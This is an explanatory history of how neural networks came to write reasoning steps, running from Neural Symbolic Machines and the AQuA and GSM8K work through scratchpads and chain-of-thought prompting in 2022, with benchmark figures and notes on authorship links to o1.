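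*Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) trained a network without giving it steps to imitate. The network answered questions using Freebase, a large database of facts, by writing short programs in a simple form of the programming language Lisp. An ordinary interpreter ran each program, and the reward depended only on how well the result matched the known answer.

Training with reward alone worked badly because an untrained network rarely earns any, so Liang and colleagues added a loop. They used the current network to search for programs that gave the right answer, kept the best one found for each question, and trained the network on those programs. They then searched again with the improved network, which found better programs to train on. On validation questions, the score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the answers and is out of 100, was 47.8 with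 reward alone, 60.1 with the loop alone and 67.2 with both. On the test questions, the system scored 69.0, compared with 66.8 for the best earlier system trained only on answers.

This is very close to Weng's borderline case of training on a model's own successful solutions, and it has the same weakness, which is that a wrong program can earn full reward by reaching the right answer. For example, if someone was born and died in the same city, a program that looks up the place of birth earns full reward on a question about the place of death. But the steps are database commands, and 63 percent of the programs had only one expression.

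Ling and colleagues mention this work as a case where training proved difficult without supervision. They avoided this difficulty by training on rationales written by people, which let their model write out its steps in words but meant that it no longer learned from the answer alone.

### 2018 and 2019: explanations, programs and bare answers

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) applied rationales outside mathematics, to judging whether one sentence follows from another, the task that Neumann and colleagues had used. Phil Blunsom was an author of both *e-SNLI* and the 2017 paper on math problems. Crowdworkers explained the right label for each of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For instance, an adult who "holds a stick" is using their hands, so they can't be walking away empty-handed.

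A network that chose the label first and then explained it got 83.96 percent of labels right, the same as one that gave no explanations. When the explanation came first and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone, accuracy fell to 81.71 percent. However, in a sample of 100 pairs, about 64 percent of the explanations that accompanied right labels were correct, compared with 35 percent when the label came first. Part of this gain came from a better design for the explaining network. The label-first network's explanations transferred badly to a broader collection of sentences, where fewer than 2 percent of those accompanying right labels were correct.

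A year later, Rajani, McCann and colleagues used pretrained models in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). They collected human explanations, called CoS-E, for a multiple-choice test of common sense. They trained GPT, OpenAI's first general pretrained language model, to write a short explanation from the question and options. Google's BERT, also pretrained, then used the explanation to pick the answer. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 63.8 to 72.6 percent.

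The test's organizers then released a harder version with five options instead of three, and the gain disappeared. The system with explanations scored 55.7 percent, while BERT alone scored 56.7. Explanations also slightly lowered scores on two other tests. One question on the harder version asked where to keep spare linens near your socks. The explanation correctly named the dresser drawer, but BERT chose something else. So even a correct explanation was of limited use when a separate model chose the answer.

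Researchers working on math problems later moved from written rationales toward programs. In *MathQA*, Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) found that only about 66,000 of AQuA's roughly 97,000 training problems were solvable by their standards. More than 17,000 were duplicates. Crowdworkers had often changed the numbers in a question but not in its rationale, which made the rationale wrong. When Amini and colleagues tried to derive programs from the rationales automatically, only 61 percent passed a human check.

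They therefore had people write formal programs for 37,200 of the problems, using 58 operations, and trained a network to produce such programs instead of rationales. The network scored 37.9 percent on AQuA's test problems, compared with 36.4 percent for Ling's. The difference was about four problems, well within the margin of error, but the new network was simpler and had less training data.

In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on questions and final answers, without the solution steps. They used a program to generate two million training questions for each of many types of school mathematics. A transformer got 76 percent right on new questions of the same types and 50 percent on questions beyond the training range, such as those with larger numbers.

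The network made the kinds of errors one would expect from a model that has to answer immediately. It scored 90 percent or more on problems that only involve addition and subtraction, and about the same on those that only involve multiplication and division. It scored only about 50 percent on expressions that mix all four operations with parentheses, which require intermediate results. It could add six 1s, but gave 6 as the sum of seven 1s. It correctly answered 14 of 40 questions from exams for British 16-year-olds, equivalent to a grade E.

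Saxton and colleagues found that their recurrent networks did better with blank steps between the question and the answer, and that the benefit grew as the number of steps rose from 0 to 16. They also tried Graves's learned halting, but it gave worse results than a fixed number of steps. This fits what Fojo and colleagues found on parity and addition.

### Why no general reasoner came of it

Ling's network started from random weights and was trained only on algebra problems. Camburu and colleagues thought the setup would be hard to transfer to general language tasks because its hidden program depended on a fixed list of mathematical operations. The network also learned English from 100,000 math problems alone, which gave it very little information about everyday things like cakes or trains to use in its reasoning.

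Rationales also took a lot of work to produce because people had to write every one, and AQuA's flaws are typical of 70,000 rationales written quickly. Imitation also limits how good a network can get, because training it to reproduce human solutions gives it no extra reward for finding a better one or avoiding a mistake that the human made.

The biggest obstacle was probably the size of the models. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that prompting for written steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. Rajani and colleagues used a pretrained model, but it was far smaller. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded from the results of 2017 to 2019 that explanations were good for transparency but did little for accuracy.

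### The case for 2017

Measured against the five parts of trained reasoning, the projects compare as follows:

| Part | Programmer-Interpreter, 2015 | Symbolic Machine, 2016 | AQuA network, 2017 | CoS-E system, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely (at most 20 tokens) |
| Steps in words | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signal from checkable answers | No | Yes | Barely | Only for the second model |
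| General pretrained model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training on its own steps | No | Yes | Hidden program only | No |

Two of the entries for 2017 are debatable. The training signal includes the correct answer option, but only as one token after a rationale of about a hundred tokens. The network also trains on programs it found itself, but the text those programs output is always written by a person. By a strict count, the 2017 system has two of the five parts. The 2016 and 2019 systems together cover all five, but no single project combined them.

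There is better evidence that Ling and colleagues influenced chain-of-thought prompting than that Graves did. Wei and colleagues credit Ling and colleagues with pioneering the use of natural-language rationales to solve math problems. They also used AQuA, the dataset collected for the 2017 paper, as one of their five math tests, and their largest model came within 2 percent of the best previous result on it. They took the four worked examples in their prompt for that test from AQuA's training set.

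The link to the verifier work of 2021 is weaker. Wei and colleagues write that Cobbe's team extended Ling's work with a larger dataset, but the new dataset had 8,500 problems, about a twelfth as many as AQuA. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) cite AQuA mainly to explain why they needed a better dataset, since too many of AQuA's problems followed templates and its solutions were poorly checked. Their work can still be counted as a descendant of Ling's, because they kept the format of a problem with a solution in words and learned from AQuA's faults.

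2017 is a good date for training a network to write its steps in words before it answers. Liang's database programs of 2016 came closer to the approach in DeepSeek's experiment with reinforcement learning alone, so 2017 is a poor date for that approach.

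## 2021: scratchpads and trained verifiers

By 2021, researchers could start with a language model that had already learned English from general text, so they no longer had to teach a network English from math problems. OpenAI's GPT-3, released a year earlier, had 175 billion parameters and had been trained on a huge amount of such text, from which it also learned something about the everyday subjects of word problems, such as cakes and trains. It was still poor at tasks that take several steps, such as adding numbers of more than three digits, even with a few solved examples in its prompt.

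Two groups worked on this weakness in the autumn of 2021. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a second model, called a verifier, to pick out correct solutions from many attempts. Nye and colleagues at Google had a model write its intermediate results in a scratchpad before answering.

### Eight thousand school problems

The OpenAI group first built GSM8K, a collection of about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each takes two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The written solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each.

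Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems, and Surge AI, a data-labeling company, organized the rest. To avoid the repeated templates that had spoiled AQuA, Cobbe and colleagues measured how similar the problems were and gave the writers feedback. Other workers then re-solved every problem, and the group fixed or discarded any with conflicting answers. A second check on a smaller sample still found disagreements on 1.7 percent of the problems. The writers explained their steps in their own words, partly because the group hoped that prose solutions would give insight into the "internal monologues" of language models.

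Even large models often made arithmetic mistakes, so the group gave them a calculator. The training solutions contain marked-up calculations, and whenever a model writes one, a program fills in the result. Ling's 2017 network had similar help from its built-in operations. Because the calculator does the arithmetic, the paper's GSM8K scores mostly measure whether a model can choose the right steps.

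### Fine-tuning on its own

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. As a baseline, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the written solutions, making 20 passes through the training set. Each model then wrote one solution per test problem.

Accuracy improved slowly with model size. If the trend continued, a model would need about 10^16 parameters, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80 percent of the test problems. Reaching that level with more training data instead would probably take at least a hundred times as much. Cobbe and colleagues call the parameter estimate naive, and it does assume that only size changes. They used it to argue for a different method.

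They also fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to give the final answer without any steps. It scored 5.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the model that wrote steps. This is much better evidence that written steps improve answers than the networks of 2017 provided, since most of those wrote rationales but still scored at chance. It doesn't show how steps help, because the model without them had less to learn from during training and less room to work when it answered, and either could explain the lower score.

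### A hundred attempts and a judge

Longer solutions give a model more chances to go wrong. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, a two-step solution is right 90 percent of the time, but an eight-step solution only 66 percent. The models of 2021 could not correct a mistake once they had written it, so a solution that went wrong seldom recovered.

Sampling many solutions gets around this, provided that something can recognize the good ones. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on only 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them will include at least one right solution 99.4 percent of the time. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to find it:

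1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the written solutions for two epochs.
2. Let the generator write 100 solutions to every training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a copy of the generator on these labels for one epoch, so that it predicts the probability that a solution is right. This copy is the verifier.
4. For a new problem, let the generator write 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier ranks highest.

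The generator trains for only two epochs because longer training makes its attempts too similar, leaving the verifier fewer distinct solutions to choose from. With more training, the generator's accuracy on a single attempt keeps rising, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right peaks within the first few epochs and then falls.

With 7,500 training problems, the second step yields about 750,000 labeled solutions without anyone having to read them. The labels are imperfect because flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right number. This may be fairly rare when the answer is a number rather than one of five options. Wei and colleagues later read 50 GSM8K solutions in which a larger model had reached the right answer, and found only one or two that had done so by luck. The 6-billion-parameter generator probably reached right answers by luck more often, since it was weaker and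 made many random attempts at each problem.

After every token, the verifier predicts how likely the solution is to end up correct. In reinforcement learning, this estimate is called a value function. Making it is harder than judging only the finished solution, and the verifiers that did so learned more slowly at first. But they ended up more accurate, perhaps because they had to follow the reasoning and could not just memorize which answers were right.

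One test problem shows the difference a verifier can make. The task is to work out how much food a kennel needs for a week if it has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3. The fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model added 5 × 7 and 2 × 7 to get 49, leaving out the number of German Shepherds and using the number of bulldogs as their daily ration. With a verifier, the system returned a solution that added the German Shepherds' 15 kilograms a day to the bulldogs' 6 and multiplied the total by 7 to get 147.

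### What the verifier bought

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so adding the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The largest version solved 55 percent of the problems. OpenAI announced that this was nearly twice the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-3, and that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60 percent on the same problems.

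The small system used about seven times as much computation per question as the large model it beat. By the rule of two operations per parameter for each token, writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as writing one with a 600-billion-parameter model. Having a verifier of the same size read all 100 roughly doubles that. Weng lists the paper under test-time compute, probably because the system uses more computation at test time in place of a larger model.

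With small training sets, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorized the answers. For the 6-billion-parameter system, accuracy rose with the number of attempts up to about 400 and then began to fall. More attempts raise the chance of including a right solution, but also of including a wrong one that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions helped. The best number to include was three to five with 100 attempts and about 30 with 3,200.

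Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly crude signs of a bad solution instead of checking it thoroughly. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) still list validators that systems can exploit or overfit among the limits of current methods. They add that drawing more samples may not help with an error that all the samples share.

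Nichols and colleagues had already ranked attempts at story writing in 2020, using human preferences as training data. At about the same time as the OpenAI group, Shen and colleagues trained a single model both to write and to rank solutions to math problems. Their solutions were mathematical expressions rather than the ordinary language used in GSM8K.

### 29 + 57, line by line

Nye and colleagues started from tasks with a known procedure and taught models to write out every stage of it. For the sum 29 + 57, the model reads the two numbers with spaces between the digits, so that each digit is a separate token, and writes the following after a marker that opens the scratchpad:

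| Text written | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The whole sum is still to do, and the carry is 0 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes into the result and the carry is 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so 8 goes in front of the 6 and the carry is 0 |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry goes in front |

The model then closes the scratchpad and writes the answer, 8 6. No line requires more than adding two digits and a carry, and copying the rest from the line above.

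For the addition experiment, the group fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Beyond a certain size, models with a scratchpad could solve such sums, but models without one failed even at the largest size. On sums of nine- or ten-digit numbers, which were not in the training data, the models with a scratchpad improved steadily as they got larger, while the others failed completely.

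A further test on addition separates the two explanations that the OpenAI experiment left open. Nye and colleagues first trained models with the scratchpad, then trained them to answer without it. These models did no better than models that had never seen the intermediate steps. For addition at least, the benefit seems to come mainly from writing the steps while answering. In Ling's 2017 experiment, by contrast, the clear benefit of rationales was in guiding the search during training.

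### Polynomials and programs

The second task was to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The model writes the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) in the scratchpad, then gives the total, 5.

In the third task, a model reads a short Python program and predicts its output. The scratchpad is a trace, which copies each line in the order it runs and gives the value of every variable after that line runs. For a program that takes the number 6 and doubles it twice, the trace shows the variable at 6, then 12, then 24. Addition and polynomials each needed a scratchpad format designed by hand, but a trace works for any program, and an ordinary Python interpreter can produce as many traces as a researcher wants.

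Nye and colleagues tested this on simple generated programs and on human-written ones. In some experiments they fine-tuned the model, and in others they used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

| Task | Method | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning (smaller model) | 31.8% | 50.7% |
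| Generated programs | Three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Generated programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written programs | Fine-tuning on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Human-written programs | The same, with programs written by the model added | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The 26.5 percent score depends on a relaxed scoring rule. The model consistently gave the final value the wrong variable name, even when the rest of its trace was correct, so the researchers decided to accept this error. Under the original rule, the score would have been about zero. With a few examples in the prompt, the model could sometimes follow the procedure but did not reproduce every detail of the format.

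The scratchpad did worse than direct answers when the model was trained on only 374 human-written tasks. This was partly because a task counted only if the model got the output right for all three test inputs. On individual inputs, the scratchpad was slightly ahead, at 24.6 percent against 22.0. Neither result was good, and learning to trace real programs clearly took more data.

To get more data, the group let the model write 80 programs for each training task and ran them in the interpreter. Many of the programs didn't do what the task asked, but their traces were still correct records of what they did. With about 17,000 new programs, the scratchpad model solved more than three times as many tasks as before, while the score for direct answers halved. Adding two much larger collections of code brought the scratchpad model to 26.6 percent. The training also made the model worse at writing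 programs. When asked to write them, the final model solved 54 percent of the tasks, compared with 62 percent for the original.

### Adaptive computation without a halting unit

Nye and colleagues shared Graves's goal of fitting computation to difficulty, but they left the network's architecture unchanged. Harder problems need longer scratchpads, so the model runs more forward passes. Adding two-digit numbers takes four lines, and adding eight-digit numbers takes ten. A loop that runs five times takes five times as many lines as one that runs once. The scratchpad ends when the model writes a closing marker, so researchers don't have to set a time penalty.

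The scratchpad model also had much less to discover than Graves's networks, which had to develop their own steps. It learned from text that spelled out every step of an algorithm, and the algorithm determined how long that text was. In this sense, the model learned a procedure whose length depends on the input rather than learning how long to compute.

Graves averaged the network's intermediate states, whereas a scratchpad forces the model to choose a definite digit at each step. Nye and colleagues expected this to keep small errors from building up, because a state that is slightly off still produces the right digit, and the next step then starts from that exact digit. Gradients cannot pass through the choice of a digit, but they don't have to, because the training text already contains the right digits and the model can learn each step separately. In a 2022 workshop version of the paper,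 Nye and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to each prediction being easier, even though the model has to make many more of them.

Extra computation alone probably isn't enough. Wei and colleagues later prompted a model to write a row of dots about as long as the equation it needed before answering, and it did no better than when it answered directly. The model hadn't been trained to use dots, so this doesn't prove that they are useless, but it suggests that a scratchpad helps largely because the model can reread the results it stores there.

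The amount of computation was also limited in practice, because the model that traced programs could write at most 512 tokens. Only 212 of the 500 human-written test tasks had traces that fit, and the group reported results for those alone.

### Long division on a grid

Recchia had already published much the same idea in September, in *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021). He fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-Neo, an off-the-shelf model with 125 million parameters, to find the remainder in a long division. After only 200 worked examples, it got more than 80 percent right. The transformer of Saxton and colleagues had got just under 40 percent right after two million examples without steps, and this was one of the tasks on which it had done worst.

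Each example records someone working on a sheet of squared paper. At each step, the person writes a digit in a certain square, looks at a square, or erases the area set aside for rough work. Recchia also added comments in braces that change nothing on the sheet, such as a note that one number is larger than another. These comments state something the model would otherwise have to work out without writing it down before its next move.

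The comparison isn't entirely fair, since GPT-Neo was larger than the earlier network and had already learned from general text. But the result makes it hard to credit scratchpads to a single group. Nye and colleagues don't cite the paper, so the two groups may well have had the idea independently. Showing models the steps was perhaps a fairly obvious idea once researchers had pretrained models that could copy and extend a pattern.

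### One missing step

The verifier system has four of the five parts of trained reasoning. The generator is a general pretrained model that writes steps in words, and its solutions are longer for harder problems. The right answers supply a training signal for the verifier. The fifth part is missing because the generator is never trained on its own solutions.

Cobbe and colleagues came close to training the generator on its own correct solutions. Their verifier starts as an exact copy of the generator and then trains on solutions that the generator wrote, many of which were labeled as reaching the right answer. Training the generator on those would have done for solutions in words what Liang and colleagues had done for database programs in 2016. Cobbe and colleagues kept the two models separate to prevent the generator from overfitting, but remarked that it should be possible in principle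 to combine them. OpenAI's announcement blurs this a little with the phrase "models that learn from their mistakes", since only the verifier learned from the generator's mistakes.

Scratchpads combine variable computation, written steps and a pretrained model. The steps are mostly digits and code, but the model writes them as text and reads them back. It learns by imitating traces from a known algorithm or an interpreter, and is not rewarded for correct answers. The model also wrote programs for extra training data, which comes close to training on its own output, but the interpreter supplied the steps.

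However, Nye and colleagues proposed the missing parts as future work. They said a clear next step was for models to learn to use a scratchpad through reinforcement learning, without being given traces. A model would earn a reward for right answers, and the reward would shrink as the model used more scratchpad tokens. They hoped the skill would transfer between tasks. The proposal is a fair outline of how DeepSeek later trained a model with rewards alone, and the token penalty resembles Graves's ponder cost. But it takes up only a few sentences and includes no experiment, so it is evidence that the idea existed in 2021, not that anyone knew it would work.

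### From the 2021 papers to o1

For o1, the best public evidence of descent is a list of names. OpenAI's credits for the model include seven of the twelve authors of the GSM8K paper:

| Author of the GSM8K paper | Credit on o1 |
|---|---|
| Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju | Foundational contributors |
| Jerry Tworek | Overall leadership of the reasoning research |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Leadership |
| Mark Chen | Leadership and executive leadership |
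| Mohammad Bavarian | Contributor |
| Christopher Hesse | Supporting leadership |

John Schulman is not on the list. The two lead authors are among only 21 foundational contributors, and three of the seven research leaders worked on the paper. Senior researchers at a company tend to work on its largest projects, so some overlap was likely, but this is more than one would expect from that alone. Weng, whose review names these papers as precursors, also had a part in o1 and is listed under supporting leadership and safety leadership.

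Shared authors don't establish that o1 used the GSM8K paper's method. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credits the initial ideas behind its reasoning breakthrough to Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, together with "Ilya and Lukasz", presumably Ilya Sutskever and Kaiser. Of these four, only Kaiser was an author of the GSM8K paper. He had also co-written a 2018 paper that gave a transformer adaptive computation time, so his involvement could also be evidence that o1 descends from Graves's work. Noam Brown, another foundational contributor, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that years of research went into o1 and that a lot of it didn't work out. Verifiers of the 2021 kind may have been part of what succeeded or part of what failed, and we can't tell which from the credits.

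The scratchpad paper has a weaker connection to o1. Only one of its twelve authors, David Dohan, appears in o1's credits, where he is listed as a core contributor. The paper is much more closely connected to the chain-of-thought prompting paper. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both, and Wei and colleagues thank four other scratchpad authors for discussions. They also call the program-tracing experiments perhaps the closest earlier work of that kind to their own.

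The two papers of 2021 came from separate traditions. Cobbe and colleagues cite Ling's work on word problems but not Graves. Nye and colleagues cite Graves and the research on teaching networks to execute programs, but neither Ling nor the GSM8K paper, which had appeared a month earlier. Wei and colleagues drew on both and made GSM8K one of their main tests, where the previous best score was the verifier's 55 percent.

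## 2020 to 2022: prompting models to work step by step

The two groups of 2021 relied mostly on training to make a model write its steps. More than a year earlier, people playing a game had found that GPT-3 would sometimes work through a sum without that training if they asked in the right way.

### Sums in a text adventure

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types what a character does or says and a language model continues the story. In mid-2020 OpenAI still restricted direct access to GPT-3, so for many people the game was the easiest way to try the model.

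According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of an April 2026 article in The Atlantic, players on the message board 4chan discovered in July 2020 that a character in the game could solve a math problem if they asked it to explain the solution step by step. The character stayed in role while it did so. One player thought this was natural, since a model built on human language should respond best when people talk to it the way they talk to each other.

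Gwern Branwen's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a list of links about models that reason in text, includes three sets of these 4chan posts. In one, players talk to Holo, a wolf deity from a series of Japanese novels. In another, arithmetic comes up in a scenario with Lilly, a character from the visual novel Katawa Shoujo. The directory gives only the year 2020 for the posts and lists them before two tweets of 17 July. That order fits the article, but a list sorted by date may put entries without a month at the start of the year.

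Prompting a model to work step by step probably helps because it changes which text is likely to come next. After a question alone, the most likely continuation is an answer with no working. People explaining a sum usually write out its parts first, and when a model imitates them, the parts it writes serve as a scratchpad.

The posts are weak evidence, because people share the replies that impress them and nobody counted how often the trick failed. The game was also a poor way to test GPT-3. Its maker, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), warned on 2 August that the model was fine-tuned on a specific dataset and not necessarily representative of GPT-3. The first reply to any custom prompt came from the older and much weaker GPT-2, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's system.

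### Twenty-one, with help

The fullest record from that summer is a post on the forum LessWrong by Zach Robertson (2020), *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. Robertson used AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers, first asking the model how to do it. After some confusion about empty lists, the conversation produced a procedure of taking the first number off the list, adding it to a running total, and repeating with the rest.

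Robertson then ran two separate conversations. One split the list into its first number and the rest, and the other kept a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the total went from 0 to 9, 12, 16 and 21, which is correct. He carried the intermediate results from one conversation to the other himself, and twice asked for a new reply when the model failed to give an answer.

Robertson also reported the model's failures. It first gave 5 as the sum of 0 and 4, and got it right after he corrected it. It added 278 and 56 correctly, as well as 245 and 76, but then gave 1,241 for 115 plus 23. He thought it had almost learned to carry.

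Readers had trouble repeating this. One who had switched on the GPT-3 version of the game pasted in Robertson's opening question and got back a suggestion to use a function called "recursive_sum". This may be because the first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2, as the game's maker had warned. Another reader pointed out that in demonstrations like these, a person can do much of the work in the prompt. That is a fair criticism of the list experiment, in which the person managed the procedure and the model did one small step at a time. The 4chan players seem to have left more of the work to the model.

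Lara Translate's summary dates Robertson's contribution to September 2020. Branwen's directory lists two posts by him from that year and places the relevant one soon after 17 July, so Lara Translate may have confused the two. On either date, the case for calling him first is weak. He opens the post by calling the idea unoriginal and claims only that he knew of no earlier implementation.

### From tweets to a paper

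Other users found related tricks within months. On 17 July a Twitter user called kleptid reported that GPT-3 could apparently learn to run through possible answers in a loop and check each one. Someone else invented a notation that let GPT-3 handle the digits in pairs when computing parity, the task on which Graves had got his clearest result, and it almost got the right answer. A user called blixt found that it helped to have the model add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. Branwen's directory also lists a 2020 experiment by someone named Brockman on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The experiment's title gives a score of 69 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. At least one person was therefore already measuring performance, but we can't tell from a single score how much the extra text contributed.

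Academics were working on this at about the same time, possibly earlier. In 2020, Shwartz and colleagues published a method that had GPT-2 and similar models generate questions, such as "what is the definition of" some word, and answers to them before answering a common-sense question. The method needed a lot of manual work for each type of task.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021) seems to be the first paper to treat this kind of prompting as a general subject. It describes ways to get GPT-3 to break a problem down before giving a verdict, and lists "serial reasoning" among its keywords. Researchers at the time usually assumed that a model learned its task from the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Reynolds and McDonell also argued that in some cases the examples only help the model locate a task it has already learned, and that a prompt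 with no examples can work better.

If they were right, a suitable sentence might work as well as a set of worked examples. They demonstrated one such sentence, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", on simple arithmetic, but didn't measure how much it helped. Someone else measured this the following year.

### Did anyone keep it quiet?

Some people who worry about rapid AI progress say that a small circle around AI Dungeon understood the trick's value and kept it from spreading, and that AI companies built it into their models once it got out. If that is true, the 18 months from July 2020 to January 2022 were partly due to people holding the trick back, and forecasters should not treat them as the time an idea normally takes.

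There is little evidence that the trick was deliberately kept secret. People who make this claim mention several sources, but the only one they point to is a Reddit comment thread. The trick was never secret in the ordinary sense, because people had described it on 4chan, on Twitter, on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and in a publicly available paper. Somebody may well have decided not to promote it, but most researchers don't look for methods on 4chan, so obscurity would be enough to explain the delay.

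Skeptics reply that researchers inside the labs had discussed the idea many times, that asking for the steps is an obvious thing to try on a math problem, and that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit. The claim about internal discussions is no better documented than the secrecy story. The other two claims fit the published record better. The groups at OpenAI and Google cited earlier research on word problems and program execution, and written steps helped only very large models. In 2020 hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use a model of that size except through GPT-3. My best guess is that a few people did keep quiet and that it made little difference.

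### Eight worked examples

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google took an ordinary few-shot prompt, which lists a few questions with their answers, and inserted a chain of thought between each question and its answer.

In one example, both prompts begin with a solved problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The new prompt includes the steps before the answer: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6. The model answered 27 when given the ordinary prompt. When given the new one, it subtracted 20 from 23 to get 3, added 6, and answered 9.

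Eight such examples were enough for four of the five sets of math problems in the paper. The group wrote them by hand and did not tune the wording. Since prompting does not change the weights, the same copy of a model can solve math problems with one prompt and do an unrelated task with the next.

The largest model they tried was Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Its score on GSM8K rose from 17.9 percent with the ordinary prompt to 56.9 percent with the chains, according to figures reproduced in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). That was a new record, but its lead over the 55 percent that OpenAI had reached with a verifier amounts to about 20 of the 1,000 test problems and could be chance. PaLM is also three times the size of GPT-3. But it wrote one solution per problem, while the OpenAI system wrote 100, and it had seen eight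 worked examples, while the OpenAI models had trained on 7,500 problems.

Google announced PaLM in April 2022, so this number was probably added to the paper in a revision. The idea dates from January, but the result that made it famous may have come a few months later.

### What small models did with it

Writing out chains of thought did not help smaller models and often lowered their scores below those with ordinary prompts, which can happen when a model bases later steps on a wrong one. Wei and colleagues describe the chains that these models wrote as fluent but illogical.

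The threshold for gains, around 100 billion parameters, is a rough estimate because the group had few models to test near that size. The GPT-3 models they tested go from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion, and the PaLM models from 62 billion to 540 billion. LaMDA, another family of Google models, includes one with 68 billion parameters and one with 137 billion.

The benefit also depends on the problem. Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, the hardest of the five collections under ordinary prompting. On problems that take a single operation, it raised scores very little or lowered them. This is consistent with the chain mainly holding intermediate results, since a one-step problem has none.

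The group read 50 wrong solutions by the largest LaMDA model. In 46 percent, the chain of thought was nearly right, with a minor error such as an arithmetic mistake or one missing step. The other 54 percent had serious errors of understanding or coherence. The group also compared two PaLM models and found that increasing the size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters fixed many of the missing steps and misunderstandings.

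The chains also helped outside mathematics, though less consistently. The tasks included joining the last letters of two words ("Lady Gaga" gives "ya"), tracking whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't, and turning requests to a robot into plans. Others were common-sense questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The chain for that question gives the pear's density as about 0.6 grams per cubic centimeter, which means it would float.

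### Three other explanations

Wei and colleagues tested three changes to the prompt on the largest LaMDA and PaLM models to find out which feature of the chain of thought raised scores.

The first variation tested whether the model benefits only from writing down the equation, by having it write the equation and nothing else before its answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps, where the equation follows directly from the question, but not much on GSM8K. So the sentences in a chain of thought help on harder problems, probably because the model uses them to work out what the question describes before it writes an equation.

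The second variation, the row of dots, tested whether extra computation is enough by itself, and the score stayed about the same. Besides the model's lack of practice with dots, another weakness of this test is that the row was only as long as the equation. For Roger's tennis balls that would be about ten dots, while the chain runs to more than twenty words, so the dots gave the model less extra computation than the chain did. The experiment rules out a short pause as the explanation for the gain, but not the possibility that a much longer one would help.

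In the third variation, the chain of thought came after the answer. The prompt still contained eight examples with full reasoning, so the score should have risen if these helped by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. The score did not rise, so the steps have to come before the answer, where they can affect it. Ling and colleagues had drawn this distinction in 2017 but had not tested it.

The gains might have come from a lucky choice of the eight examples. Changing only the order of the examples in a prompt can move GPT-3's accuracy between 54.3 and 93.4 percent on one test of whether a film review is positive. Two other members of the group therefore wrote their own chains for the same questions, and the first writer produced a terser set. The group also tried three sets of examples written by other people and drawn at random from GSM8K. The scores varied, but every set beat the ordinary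 prompt by a wide margin.

These controls separate the paper from everything that GPT-3 users had posted. The 4chan players had seen that the trick could work, but they had no way to tell whether it worked because of the steps, the character, or the number of times they had asked.

### One sentence

In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, removed the examples from the prompt. They gave the model a question and began its reply with "Let's think step by step", which the model then continued. They then gave it the question and its reasoning again, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that it would finish with an answer that a program could read.

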